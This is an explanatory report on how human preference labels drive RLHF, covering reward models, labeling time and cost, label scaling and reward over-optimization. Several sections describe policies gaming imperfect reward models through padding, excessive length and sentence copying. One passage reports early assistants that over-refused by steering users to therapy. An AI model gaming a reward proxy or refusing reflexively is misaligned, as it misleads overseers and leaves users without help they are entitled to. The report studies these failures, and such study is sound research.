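# Human Preference Labels in RLHF: The Limits Set by Labeling Speed and Labeler Disagreement

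## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, but skill at prediction does not by itself make the model follow instructions or tell the truth. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a training algorithm then shifts the model toward the kind of answers they picked.

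Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method roughly its present form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which covered Atari games and simulated robots and had people choose between video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used it to build InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human judges preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many. Developers now apply many other techniques after the first stage of training, but these developed around RLHF's core methods (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Reinforcement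 Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still presents the same sequence of steps as the standard one.

### One post and two summaries

A small example shows the steps. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, the weather is too poor for swimming, and he is nervous.

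The post is the prompt. The language model in training, called the policy, produces candidate responses to it, and other versions of the model can supply more. Stiennon and colleagues print summaries of this post, two of which are described here. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and the nerves, and asks for tips. Summary B mentions the girl the poster met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do, but leaves out that this is his first date.

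A labeler, meaning a person paid to judge model responses, now reads the post and both summaries and is instructed to pick the summary that more faithfully conveys the post to someone who will never see it. Neither summary contains a falsehood. A labeler who thinks the nerves are the point of the post will probably pick A, while one who thinks the advice depends on how little the couple know each other may well pick B. If this labeler picks A, the dataset gains one comparison, made up of the post, the two summaries and the choice.

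A labeler who has read two summaries could grade each one instead of choosing between them. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute scores in early experiments but found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, while comparisons taught the model almost as much. However, a comparison doesn't record how strongly the labeler felt. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which responses of type A always look worth 1 to the labeler, while responses of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the other 60%. B is worth more on average, at 4, but A wins most of the comparisons.

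### From choices to scores

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to give each response a single score. Engineers usually start from a language model, remove the final layer (the one that outputs the next word) and attach a layer that outputs one number. They then need a rule connecting scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

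P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two summaries, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a labeler chooses A is 50%. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the gap of 0.8 raises that chance to 69%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

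Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The quantity to minimize, the loss, is

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the response the labeler preferred (w for winner), y_l the one the labeler passed over, and the average runs over all comparisons in the dataset. With the scores above, a labeler who takes A adds a loss of −log 0.69, about 0.37. A labeler who takes B adds 1.17. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the choice, with a force equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. So a choice of A widens the gap with force 0.31, and a choice of B narrows it with force 0.69.

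The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every summary of the post leaves all the predictions unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and teams choose a zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged 0.

The formula also goes wrong when the gap is very wide. It predicts almost no chance that a labeler will pick the worse response, but people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a labeler responds at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

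The formula also has no term for who made the choice. If 69 of 100 labelers choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is 0.8, whether all 100 were wavering or 69 were certain of A and 31 were just as certain of B.

### Training against the scores

With the reward model in hand, the labelers can go home for a while. The policy writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in the language-model experiments described here a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring summaries likelier and low-scoring ones rarer. This repeats over many thousands of posts. The quantity that the algorithm tries to maximize is the average of

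r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

over prompts x and responses y that the policy itself produces. The first term is the score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to the same response. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The whole term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

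Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which makes the penalty weak but still limits how much the policy can change. At that setting, the 0.8 gap in score between the two summaries offsets a log ratio of 40, so the policy could make the better response e^40 times likelier before the penalty cancelled the gain. Over a response of 100 tokens, that means making each token only about 1.5 times likelier.

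According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted somewhat. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a text continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often produce nonsense that scores well. Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties and found a pattern known as over-optimization. Labelers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labelers' judgments.

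### Why labelers cannot do the scoring themselves

Having people score each response as the policy writes it would be simpler than training a reward model and safer against over-optimization, but Christiano and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive". Their game-playing agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the researchers estimated that the amount of human feedback required had to fall by several orders of magnitude. With a learned reward, people judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior.

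Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices to train a model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Each choice was the best of four continuations, so labelers read at most 20,000. A reward model trained on these choices then scored 2 million continuations during reinforcement learning, at least 100 for each one that a person read. If people had scored them instead, reading all 2 million would have taken over 5,500 hours at ten seconds each, an optimistic assumption for anything longer than a sentence or two. Training would also have stopped nearly 2,000 times to wait for them, because the algorithm updates the policy after every batch of 1,024 continuations and needs the scores before it can go on. The 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

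The ratio is not always so lopsided. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so the labelers read roughly 130,000 to 300,000 responses. The reinforcement learning run scored 256,000, a number labelers could have handled. However, the responses they had read were different ones, most of them from earlier models, and the ones that needed scoring did not exist until training was under way. In both projects, the reward model had to score text that no labeler had seen.

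So each label has to generalize, and the training signal depends on what the reward model learns from it. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by swapping the roles of people in human-written summaries, so that the wrong person was doing things. The larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. On news articles, which it had never trained on, it matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labelers matched one another (66.9%). It had also learned an unintended bias toward longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. People did not show the same bias, so training a policy on the reward model's scores can reward padding.

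### Two limits, and what "fundamental" means

Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF by where they arise (the human feedback, the reward model or the policy) and label each one tractable or fundamental. A problem is tractable if better methods could reasonably solve it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. When a problem is fundamental, developers should either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safety measures. Casper and colleagues describe this distinction as soft.

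This report covers two of the problems that Casper and colleagues list as fundamental. The first is a trade-off between cost and quality in collecting feedback. Budgets are limited, and the most valuable labels, such as judgments of long conversations, take the most effort. Stiennon and colleagues' training set took thousands of labeler hours, and the expense kept them from collecting an equal amount of human-written summaries for comparison. The second problem is that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. Casper and colleagues cite published agreement rates (the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response) of 63% to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that standard practice treats the disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins when people differ.

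It is debatable whether either limit should be called "fundamental." The first arises because diverse, high-quality examples take more effort to obtain, which is true of any method that learns from people. Replacing RLHF would remove this trade-off only if the new method did without human judgments. On the second, labeler disagreement, Casper and colleagues concede in an appendix that the problem belongs to AI alignment in general rather than to RLHF. They also recommend algorithms that model several evaluators separately, and a system with several reward models, all fitted to human feedback, would still seem to count as RLHF by their definition. Their claim is strongest for the standard setup, which gives each response one score and keeps no record of who preferred what.

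In *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) try to turn both limits into a theorem. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse values, computationally feasible and robust all at once. They estimate that truly global representation needs 10 million to 100 million samples, while current practice uses 1,000 to 10,000. The second figure is too low. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 labels for summarization in 2019, and the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected yield several hundred thousand pairs. If the first figure is right, the gap is still large, but much smaller than the paper claims.

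The limits set by labeling speed and labeler disagreement are also connected. To save time, teams usually have only one labeler judge each comparison, so they can't see whether a second labeler would have chosen differently. Methods that record this disagreement need more labels, which take more time to collect.

Casper and colleagues classify labeler mistakes caused by haste or inattention as tractable, because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, even if nothing removes them entirely. But when one labeler chooses A and another chooses B, the choices alone don't show whether the cause was haste or different values. Because labeling is slow, people can read only a fraction of what the policy writes, which leaves open how many comparisons are enough and which responses to compare. It is also unclear whether labelers who disagree have made a mistake or want different things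 and, if they want different things, whose preference the score should follow.

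## Estimating how many labels are needed and how long they take

How many comparisons a team can collect depends on how long each one takes. The best published timings come from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on summarizing novels. OpenAI trained a model to summarize passages from each novel, then had it summarize the summaries until a single one covered the whole book. Labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, and 4 minutes to write a summary themselves. One comparison therefore takes about 4 minutes, more than half of it spent reading the passage.

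Reading time is another reason to split up the books. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole novel. Wu and colleagues estimate that the labeler time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to read at most 2,000 whole books.

A team can also save reading time by asking several questions about each passage. The book project typically collected three comparisons at a time, which cuts the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison and the total to 2.3 minutes. The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes, probably because the three comparisons were usually between pairs of the same three summaries, so labelers read three summaries instead of six.

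These timings are outdated and come from a project that capped passage summaries at 128 tokens. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds, about 7 minutes, for a plain choice between two responses, even after excluding outliers such as breaks. The queries were deliberately hard and the responses were long.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

The table converts these timings to labeler hours. Its last column assumes 40 labelers, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues hired, each judging for 40 hours a week.

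| Kind of comparison | Minutes each | Hours for 100,000 | Weeks for 40 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per passage (2021) | 4.0 | 6,700 | 4.2 |
| Three per passage, calculated (2021) | 2.3 | 3,800 | 2.4 |
| Three per passage, measured (2021) | 1.8 | 3,000 | 1.9 |
| Hard queries, long responses (2025) | 7.0 | 11,600 | 7.3 |

The labeling times in the 2021 rows are probably too low, because they describe the lowest level of the book task, where labelers read the original text. Wu and colleagues also give a rougher estimate of 10 to 15 minutes for a set of three comparisons, which seems to include the higher levels, where labelers read summaries of summaries. That is 3.3 to 5 minutes per comparison, or 5,600 to 8,300 hours for 100,000 comparisons.

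In real projects, labelers also spend time on work other than new comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary without having seen the post before they compared the summaries. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers check labelers against one another but produced fewer new comparisons. At 4.0 minutes each, the project's 64,832 comparisons would have taken about 4,300 hours, which is consistent with the "thousands of labeler hours" it reported.

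A team of 40 labelers takes between two weeks and two months to make 100,000 comparisons. That is affordable, but labels become less useful as the policy changes, so developers may have to pay for labeling more than once.

The table also assumes that only one labeler judges each comparison. With three, the first row rises to 20,000 hours, or 12.5 weeks. Stiennon and colleagues tested the benefit of extra labelers on the pairs that enough labelers had judged. Single labels matched the researchers' own choices 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three matched them 77% of the time. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

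A rough calculation supports that decision. Suppose the researchers' choice is the right answer, and measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A single label that is right 72% of the time carries about 0.145 bits, and a three-label vote that is right 77% of the time carries about 0.22. Three labels used on three different comparisons therefore give about 0.43 bits, twice as much as the vote. This calculation assumes that each comparison has a right answer. If labelers want different things, the second and third labels on the same comparison would reveal the disagreement.

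### Ranking several responses at once

Ouyang and colleagues spread the reading time over more comparisons by having labelers rank four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses orders all K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Their 33,000 prompts therefore produced between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Those pairs carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because some of them follow from others. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking already implies that A is above C. Comparing three responses pair by pair has eight possible outcomes, but two are circular (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, or the reverse) and can't occur in a ranking. A ranking therefore has six possible outcomes and gives at most log₂(6) ≈ 2.58 bits, while three independent choices can give up to 3 bits.

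The shortfall grows with the length of the ranking. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to order nine responses, so a ranking of nine carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits. That is about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could carry, although the ranking also yields 36 pairs. One labeler also judges all 36 pairs in the same sitting, so misreading the prompt may affect every one of them.

Ranking nine responses saves the labeler a lot of work compared with judging the same 36 pairs separately. Judging the pairs would mean reading 72 responses, counting repeats, while ranking means reading each of the nine once, apart from looking back. But the team learns less from the ranking than the number of pairs suggests.

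At first the InstructGPT researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it memorized its training examples and did worse on new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training updates the reward model on that response eight times in one pass.

They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The reward model scores each of the nine responses once, the loss averages over the 36 pairs, and training updates the model once for all of them. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data. It also took less compute, since by their count it needed 9 runs of the reward model instead of the 36 in the shuffled version. Because the loss is an average, a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more than a prompt with 6.

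### What more labels buy

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, roughly tripling the number of comparisons would raise accuracy as much as doubling the model's size. If the trend continued past 64,000, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 would take another 6,700 labeler hours at 4.0 minutes each and raise accuracy by about 1.1%. A larger reward model needs more computing but no extra labeler time.

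These experiments date from 2020 and cover only three doublings of the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) covers almost nine. It also measures how much better responses get when a reward model picks them, which is closer to what a developer wants. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels in place of human labelers, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of those labels. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to prompts it had not trained on, and the 70B model scored the picks.

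The gain over an average response grew as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line explained 57%. A log M curve, in which every doubling of M adds the same gain, explained 99.0%. A statistical test could not distinguish the two curves for that model, though the tests favored √(log M) for the 1.7B and 4B models without label noise. The 2020 result, a steady 1.1% increase in accuracy per doubling, is therefore compatible with the new one, although accuracy and reward gain are different measures.

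On either curve, each additional label adds less than the one before. Under √(log M), going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 167 times as many new labels.

Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model. Suppose the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and a policy that knows nothing about the rest can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of n draws lies roughly σ√(2 log n) above the average, which rises very slowly. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. The full result is

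gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. With few comparisons and a loose limit on K, the extra freedom brings no reliable gain and risks over-optimization.

The derivation crudely assumes that a comparison gives no information about any response outside it. The trained reward models had to generalize to new responses, and their results still followed the curve, so the experiment is better evidence for the curve than the derivation is.

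It is less clear how far this applies to human labelers. One version of the experiment added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, and the curve still explained about 95% of the variation in the reported fits for the two smaller reward models. The noise is a fair imitation of careless labelers, but not of labelers who want different things, because all the labels came from one set of scores. The researchers list a test with human preferences as future work.

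All of these curves also assume that each new label is as good as the last, which was not true of the data in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them labeled by language models. In an early version of this collection, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs produced a reward model no better than the one they had started from. After labelers, and language models guided by the labelers' judgments, had filtered and corrected the data, about 290,000 pairs were enough to train an 8B-parameter reward model that beat the best earlier open one, which had 70B parameters.

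They also varied how carefully people checked the pairs. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this average by 0.4 points. Giving labelers written guidance on what to look for in each case raised it by 1.1 points. When labelers could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code, the gain was 3.2 points. Looking things up takes time, but the time saved by skipping it may not make up for the smaller gain.

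This seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, who found that keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them, and that excluding the labelers with the poorest agreement did not help. But their labelers had all trained on the same task under the same instructions, so even low-confidence labels tended to be correct. Pairs from 40 public sources have no such common standard. Adding labels of unknown quality may not help at all, although adding more labels of the same kind helps a little.

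Liu and colleagues also cite concurrent work in which more data kept improving reward models on objective questions but not on subjective ones. If that holds up, collecting more labels will help least on the questions where people disagree.

### Dataset sizes and prices

The sizes of published datasets are hard to compare because the units differ. The 64,832 items in the summarization set from 2020 are comparisons, while the 33,000 in the InstructGPT set from 2022 are prompts, each with a ranking. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) has 37,120 samples after filtering, with responses rated by about 200 labelers in the United States on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. At least two people also reviewed each annotation. Language models and reward models, rather than people, made most of the judgments for the 26 million pairs that Liu and colleagues finally used.

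For the newer *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five labelers judged every pair independently, which takes three to five times the labeler hours of single labels at equal reading speed. The project used the extra labels to clean the data. It recorded the average of the three scores closest to one another as the preference and dropped the pair if even those three were too far apart, which removed most of the disagreement that the extra labels could have shown.

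Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that NVIDIA's HelpSteer line includes the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore mostly have to guess how many labels the leading AI companies buy.

Prices are a little better known. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs $1 or more, in some cases above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a strong language model costs less than one cent. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost from $100,000 to over $1 million with human labelers and less than $1,000 with AI feedback. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but we can check them against the labeling times. One dollar for a 4-minute comparison is $15 an hour, before the company that supplies the labelers takes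 its share. For a 7-minute comparison, it is less than $9 an hour, so hard prompts with long responses probably cost well over a dollar each.

Teams usually buy labels in bulk. Lambert describes a fairly small contract as one of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer spends the first weeks calibrating the instructions and should expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. At $1 to $10 per comparison, the contract buys 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons, but fewer will be usable.

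### Choosing a form of feedback

Labelers spend so much of their time reading that it makes sense to ask what else they could provide once they have finished.

A choice between two responses gives at most one bit of information, and less if the answer was predictable. When a reward model correctly assigns a 95% probability to the labeler picking one of the responses, the choice gives only 0.29 bits on average, which is a reason to select pairs whose answers are harder to predict. At 4.0 minutes per comparison, a single pair gives at most 0.25 bits per minute. Comparing all three pairs from a set of three summaries gives at most 2.58 bits in 5.4 minutes, or 0.48 bits per minute, so grouping nearly doubles the maximum rate.

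Writing a demonstration takes 6.5 minutes, including the reading. Wu and colleagues estimate that a demonstration could in principle provide thousands of bits of information, while a comparison provides less than one. Nevertheless, reinforcement learning from comparisons did well compared with imitating demonstrations in their experiments, and its advantage was clearer when they measured by labeler time. Much of the information in a written summary presumably concerns incidental wording, whereas all the information in a comparison is about which response is better.

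A numerical rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to 2.8 bits and requires reading only one response. In the book project, a reward model trained on such ratings was about as accurate as one trained on comparisons. However, one labeler's 5 may be another's 6. Comparing two responses avoids this problem because the same person judges both. Liu and colleagues ruled out ratings because they could not hold people and language models to a shared standard.

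A compromise is to ask labelers which response is better and by how much. Stiennon and colleagues used a 9-point confidence scale, and Lambert describes a 5-point scale and an 8-point scale that doesn't allow ties. But developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model, because the loss function in those projects requires it.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* asked labelers to explain every judgment in one or two sentences. For its predecessor, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the researchers used a language model to sort such explanations by the reasons given. Reasons close to the official criteria, such as correctness, came up in 90.1% of explanations, style in 5.9%, and flattery or similar factors in 1.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that labelers followed the instruction to focus on substance, but it could also mean that labelers know which reasons they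 are supposed to give. Earlier studies found that style sways people's judgments, and labelers can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

The most promising figures come from asking labelers to mark the parts of a response they like or dislike. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 36 seconds more than a plain choice. Each disliked passage produced an additional synthetic training pair, so labelers generated an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, at about 44 seconds each.

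As with rankings, this count overstates the method's benefit, because all 10.4 pairs come from the same two responses and the same reader. In an earlier test, which they called very exploratory, Wu and colleagues had labelers highlight errors in summaries and found that training on the highlights first did not improve their reward models. Still, 36 seconds adds little to the seven minutes a labeler has already spent reading. The 2025 study leaves open whether labelers could mark up just one response, which would reduce the reading.

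## Keeping labels current while the model changes

A labeler's choice between two responses remains valid but becomes less useful as training changes the policy, which before long writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from. A reward model that never sees the new kind of response can quickly lose accuracy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, gives this as the reason for collecting new comparisons before each round of training.

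A reward model's bias toward length, for example, can do more harm as the policy changes. Longer responses may really be better within the range of lengths that labelers saw, but training can push the policy past that range while the reward model's scores keep rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

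Developers therefore collect on-policy data, meaning comparisons of responses from the current version of the policy. Lambert says that in practice they use the term loosely for responses from the current family of models. He adds that the need for such data is not well documented, although several developers have described training in repeated stages.

### One cycle

In the Reddit example, suppose the team samples new pairs of summaries from the policy after a first round of training. Training tends to narrow the range of what a policy writes, so two summaries from the same version may be nearly identical. To keep some variety, Anthropic collected responses from several versions at once, and Meta took the two responses in each pair from different models.

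Labelers then compare the new pairs, and the team refits the reward model. The old comparisons usually stay in the training set, partly because they were expensive. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained a new reward model from the original language model each time, using all the labels collected so far. The policy then trains against the new reward model until its summaries have changed enough to need another batch of labels.

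### What happens without fresh labels

To measure over-optimization directly, researchers would need people's opinions of the responses at every stage of many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the labels for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a smaller model's score while tracking the gold score.

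The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

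reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

Here a sets how fast the gain climbs, and b sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the chosen responses are no better than the starting policy's by the gold standard, although the small model scores them far higher. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

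At any given distance from the starting policy, policies trained with the KL penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it. The penalty acted like stopping training early, which avoids the decline in gold score but also ends the improvement. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially, so extra training on old labels could not replace new ones. At 4 minutes each, 2,000 comparisons take about 133 hours, or a week's work for three or four people.

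Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues later proposed that the best achievable gain from M comparisons grows slowly, as √(log M). In their theory, the limit on how far to optimize, measured in KL divergence, should grow with log M. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of roughly log n − 1, so n can grow about in proportion to M. With ten times as many comparisons, a team could choose among about ten times as many responses before the reward model's scores became misleading.

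This refines the 2022 result, though the gain still rises at first with the square root of the KL divergence. But Aouad and colleagues drew all their responses from one fixed model, so their curve describes adding more labels of the same kind. They leave comparisons chosen in light of earlier results to future work.

Gao and colleagues also point out that labelers' choices can differ from what people intend. Their experiment leaves out this further source of over-optimization.

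*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence from human labels too. Researchers at Anthropic split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. The second reward model is only a stand-in for people and may share some of the first one's mistakes, so the gap between the first model's scores and people's judgments could be wider.

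### What a refresh is worth

Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a policy can score well without producing good responses. The first is that any reward model makes some random errors, so the highest-scoring responses include some that were overrated by chance. New labels on the current policy's responses don't remove this problem, because the new reward model makes random errors too. The second is that the policy has moved beyond the kinds of responses the reward model was trained on. Fresh labels can fix this second problem, which the researchers think is mainly responsible for the b term in their formulas.

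They use the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a team covers the total distance d in k rounds of length d/k and fits a new reward model before each one. The total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The refreshes add b·d·log k compared with a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 7 rounds to 14 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

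The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, which may require a full new set of labels each round. If so, going from two rounds to eight takes four times as many labels and triples the extra gain. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula with repeated rounds, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies, one on 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and the other on a dataset of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the start, a middle phase and the latest policies. Human labelers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that newer data helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly refreshes. In the middle phase, the original model wrote the responses and an early reward model picked the best of several (most often 16), so some of the benefit may come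 from having better responses to compare. The researchers also suspect that their labelers improved during the project.

The earlier results from Ziegler and colleagues are mixed. For continuing text in a given style, labels collected during training were no better than labels collected beforehand. The researchers suggest that the timing mattered less here because style tasks need so few labels in total. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with labels collected during training over the one trained with labels collected beforehand 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, though the paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%. Even the higher figure warrants some caution, because in the same set of evaluations a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time on Reddit posts.

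### How developers ran the loop

OpenAI's experiments, Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2 have published label counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta followed the same approach for its next generation of models.

| Project | How often new labels arrived | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Continuously, with 19 refits of the reward model | Up to 60,000 choices among four summaries |
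| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 comparisons, added to 140,000 earlier ones |
| *Llama 2* | 14 weekly batches | 5,561 in the first batch, 249,356 in the last, 1.4 million in total |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Six rounds | New comparisons in every round |

The OpenAI system paused training whenever label collection fell behind a set schedule. The schedule required most of the labels early. By halfway through training, labelers had to have supplied three quarters of the labels that remained to be collected when training began. The system also kept at least 1,000 requests waiting so that labelers would not run out of work.

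Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels during training was too complicated. A bug in the labeling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to fixed data to find it. Quality control was also harder, because by the time they identified an unreliable labeler, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. Labelers were also rewarding copied sentences, probably because these are quick to check for accuracy, and the researchers didn't notice in time. The final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

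They recommended working in batches instead. The team collects labels, fits the reward model, leaves it unchanged while the policy trains, and then collects the next batch. The labels are somewhat older when the team uses them, but there is time to check them first. That seems a good trade, because doubling the number of rounds adds little in the calculation by Gao and colleagues.

Anthropic collected about 4,400 new comparisons a week. The later comparisons were harder to learn from than the earlier ones. The final reward model matched labelers' choices on 74% of test comparisons from the start of the project, 70% of those from the middle phase and 67% of those from the latest policies. As responses improve, the difference between two of them tends to shrink.

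New labels also have to identify better behavior for the policy to learn. For helpfulness, Anthropic's labelers picked the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, which is useful for finding weaknesses. Some early policies trained on this data told users to seek therapy at any sign of distress. Bai and colleagues describe these policies as over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. Their harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the data, so more comparisons of the same kind would mostly have confirmed that refusing is safe, without showing what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. The team reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts and planned to have labelers choose the best response in future.

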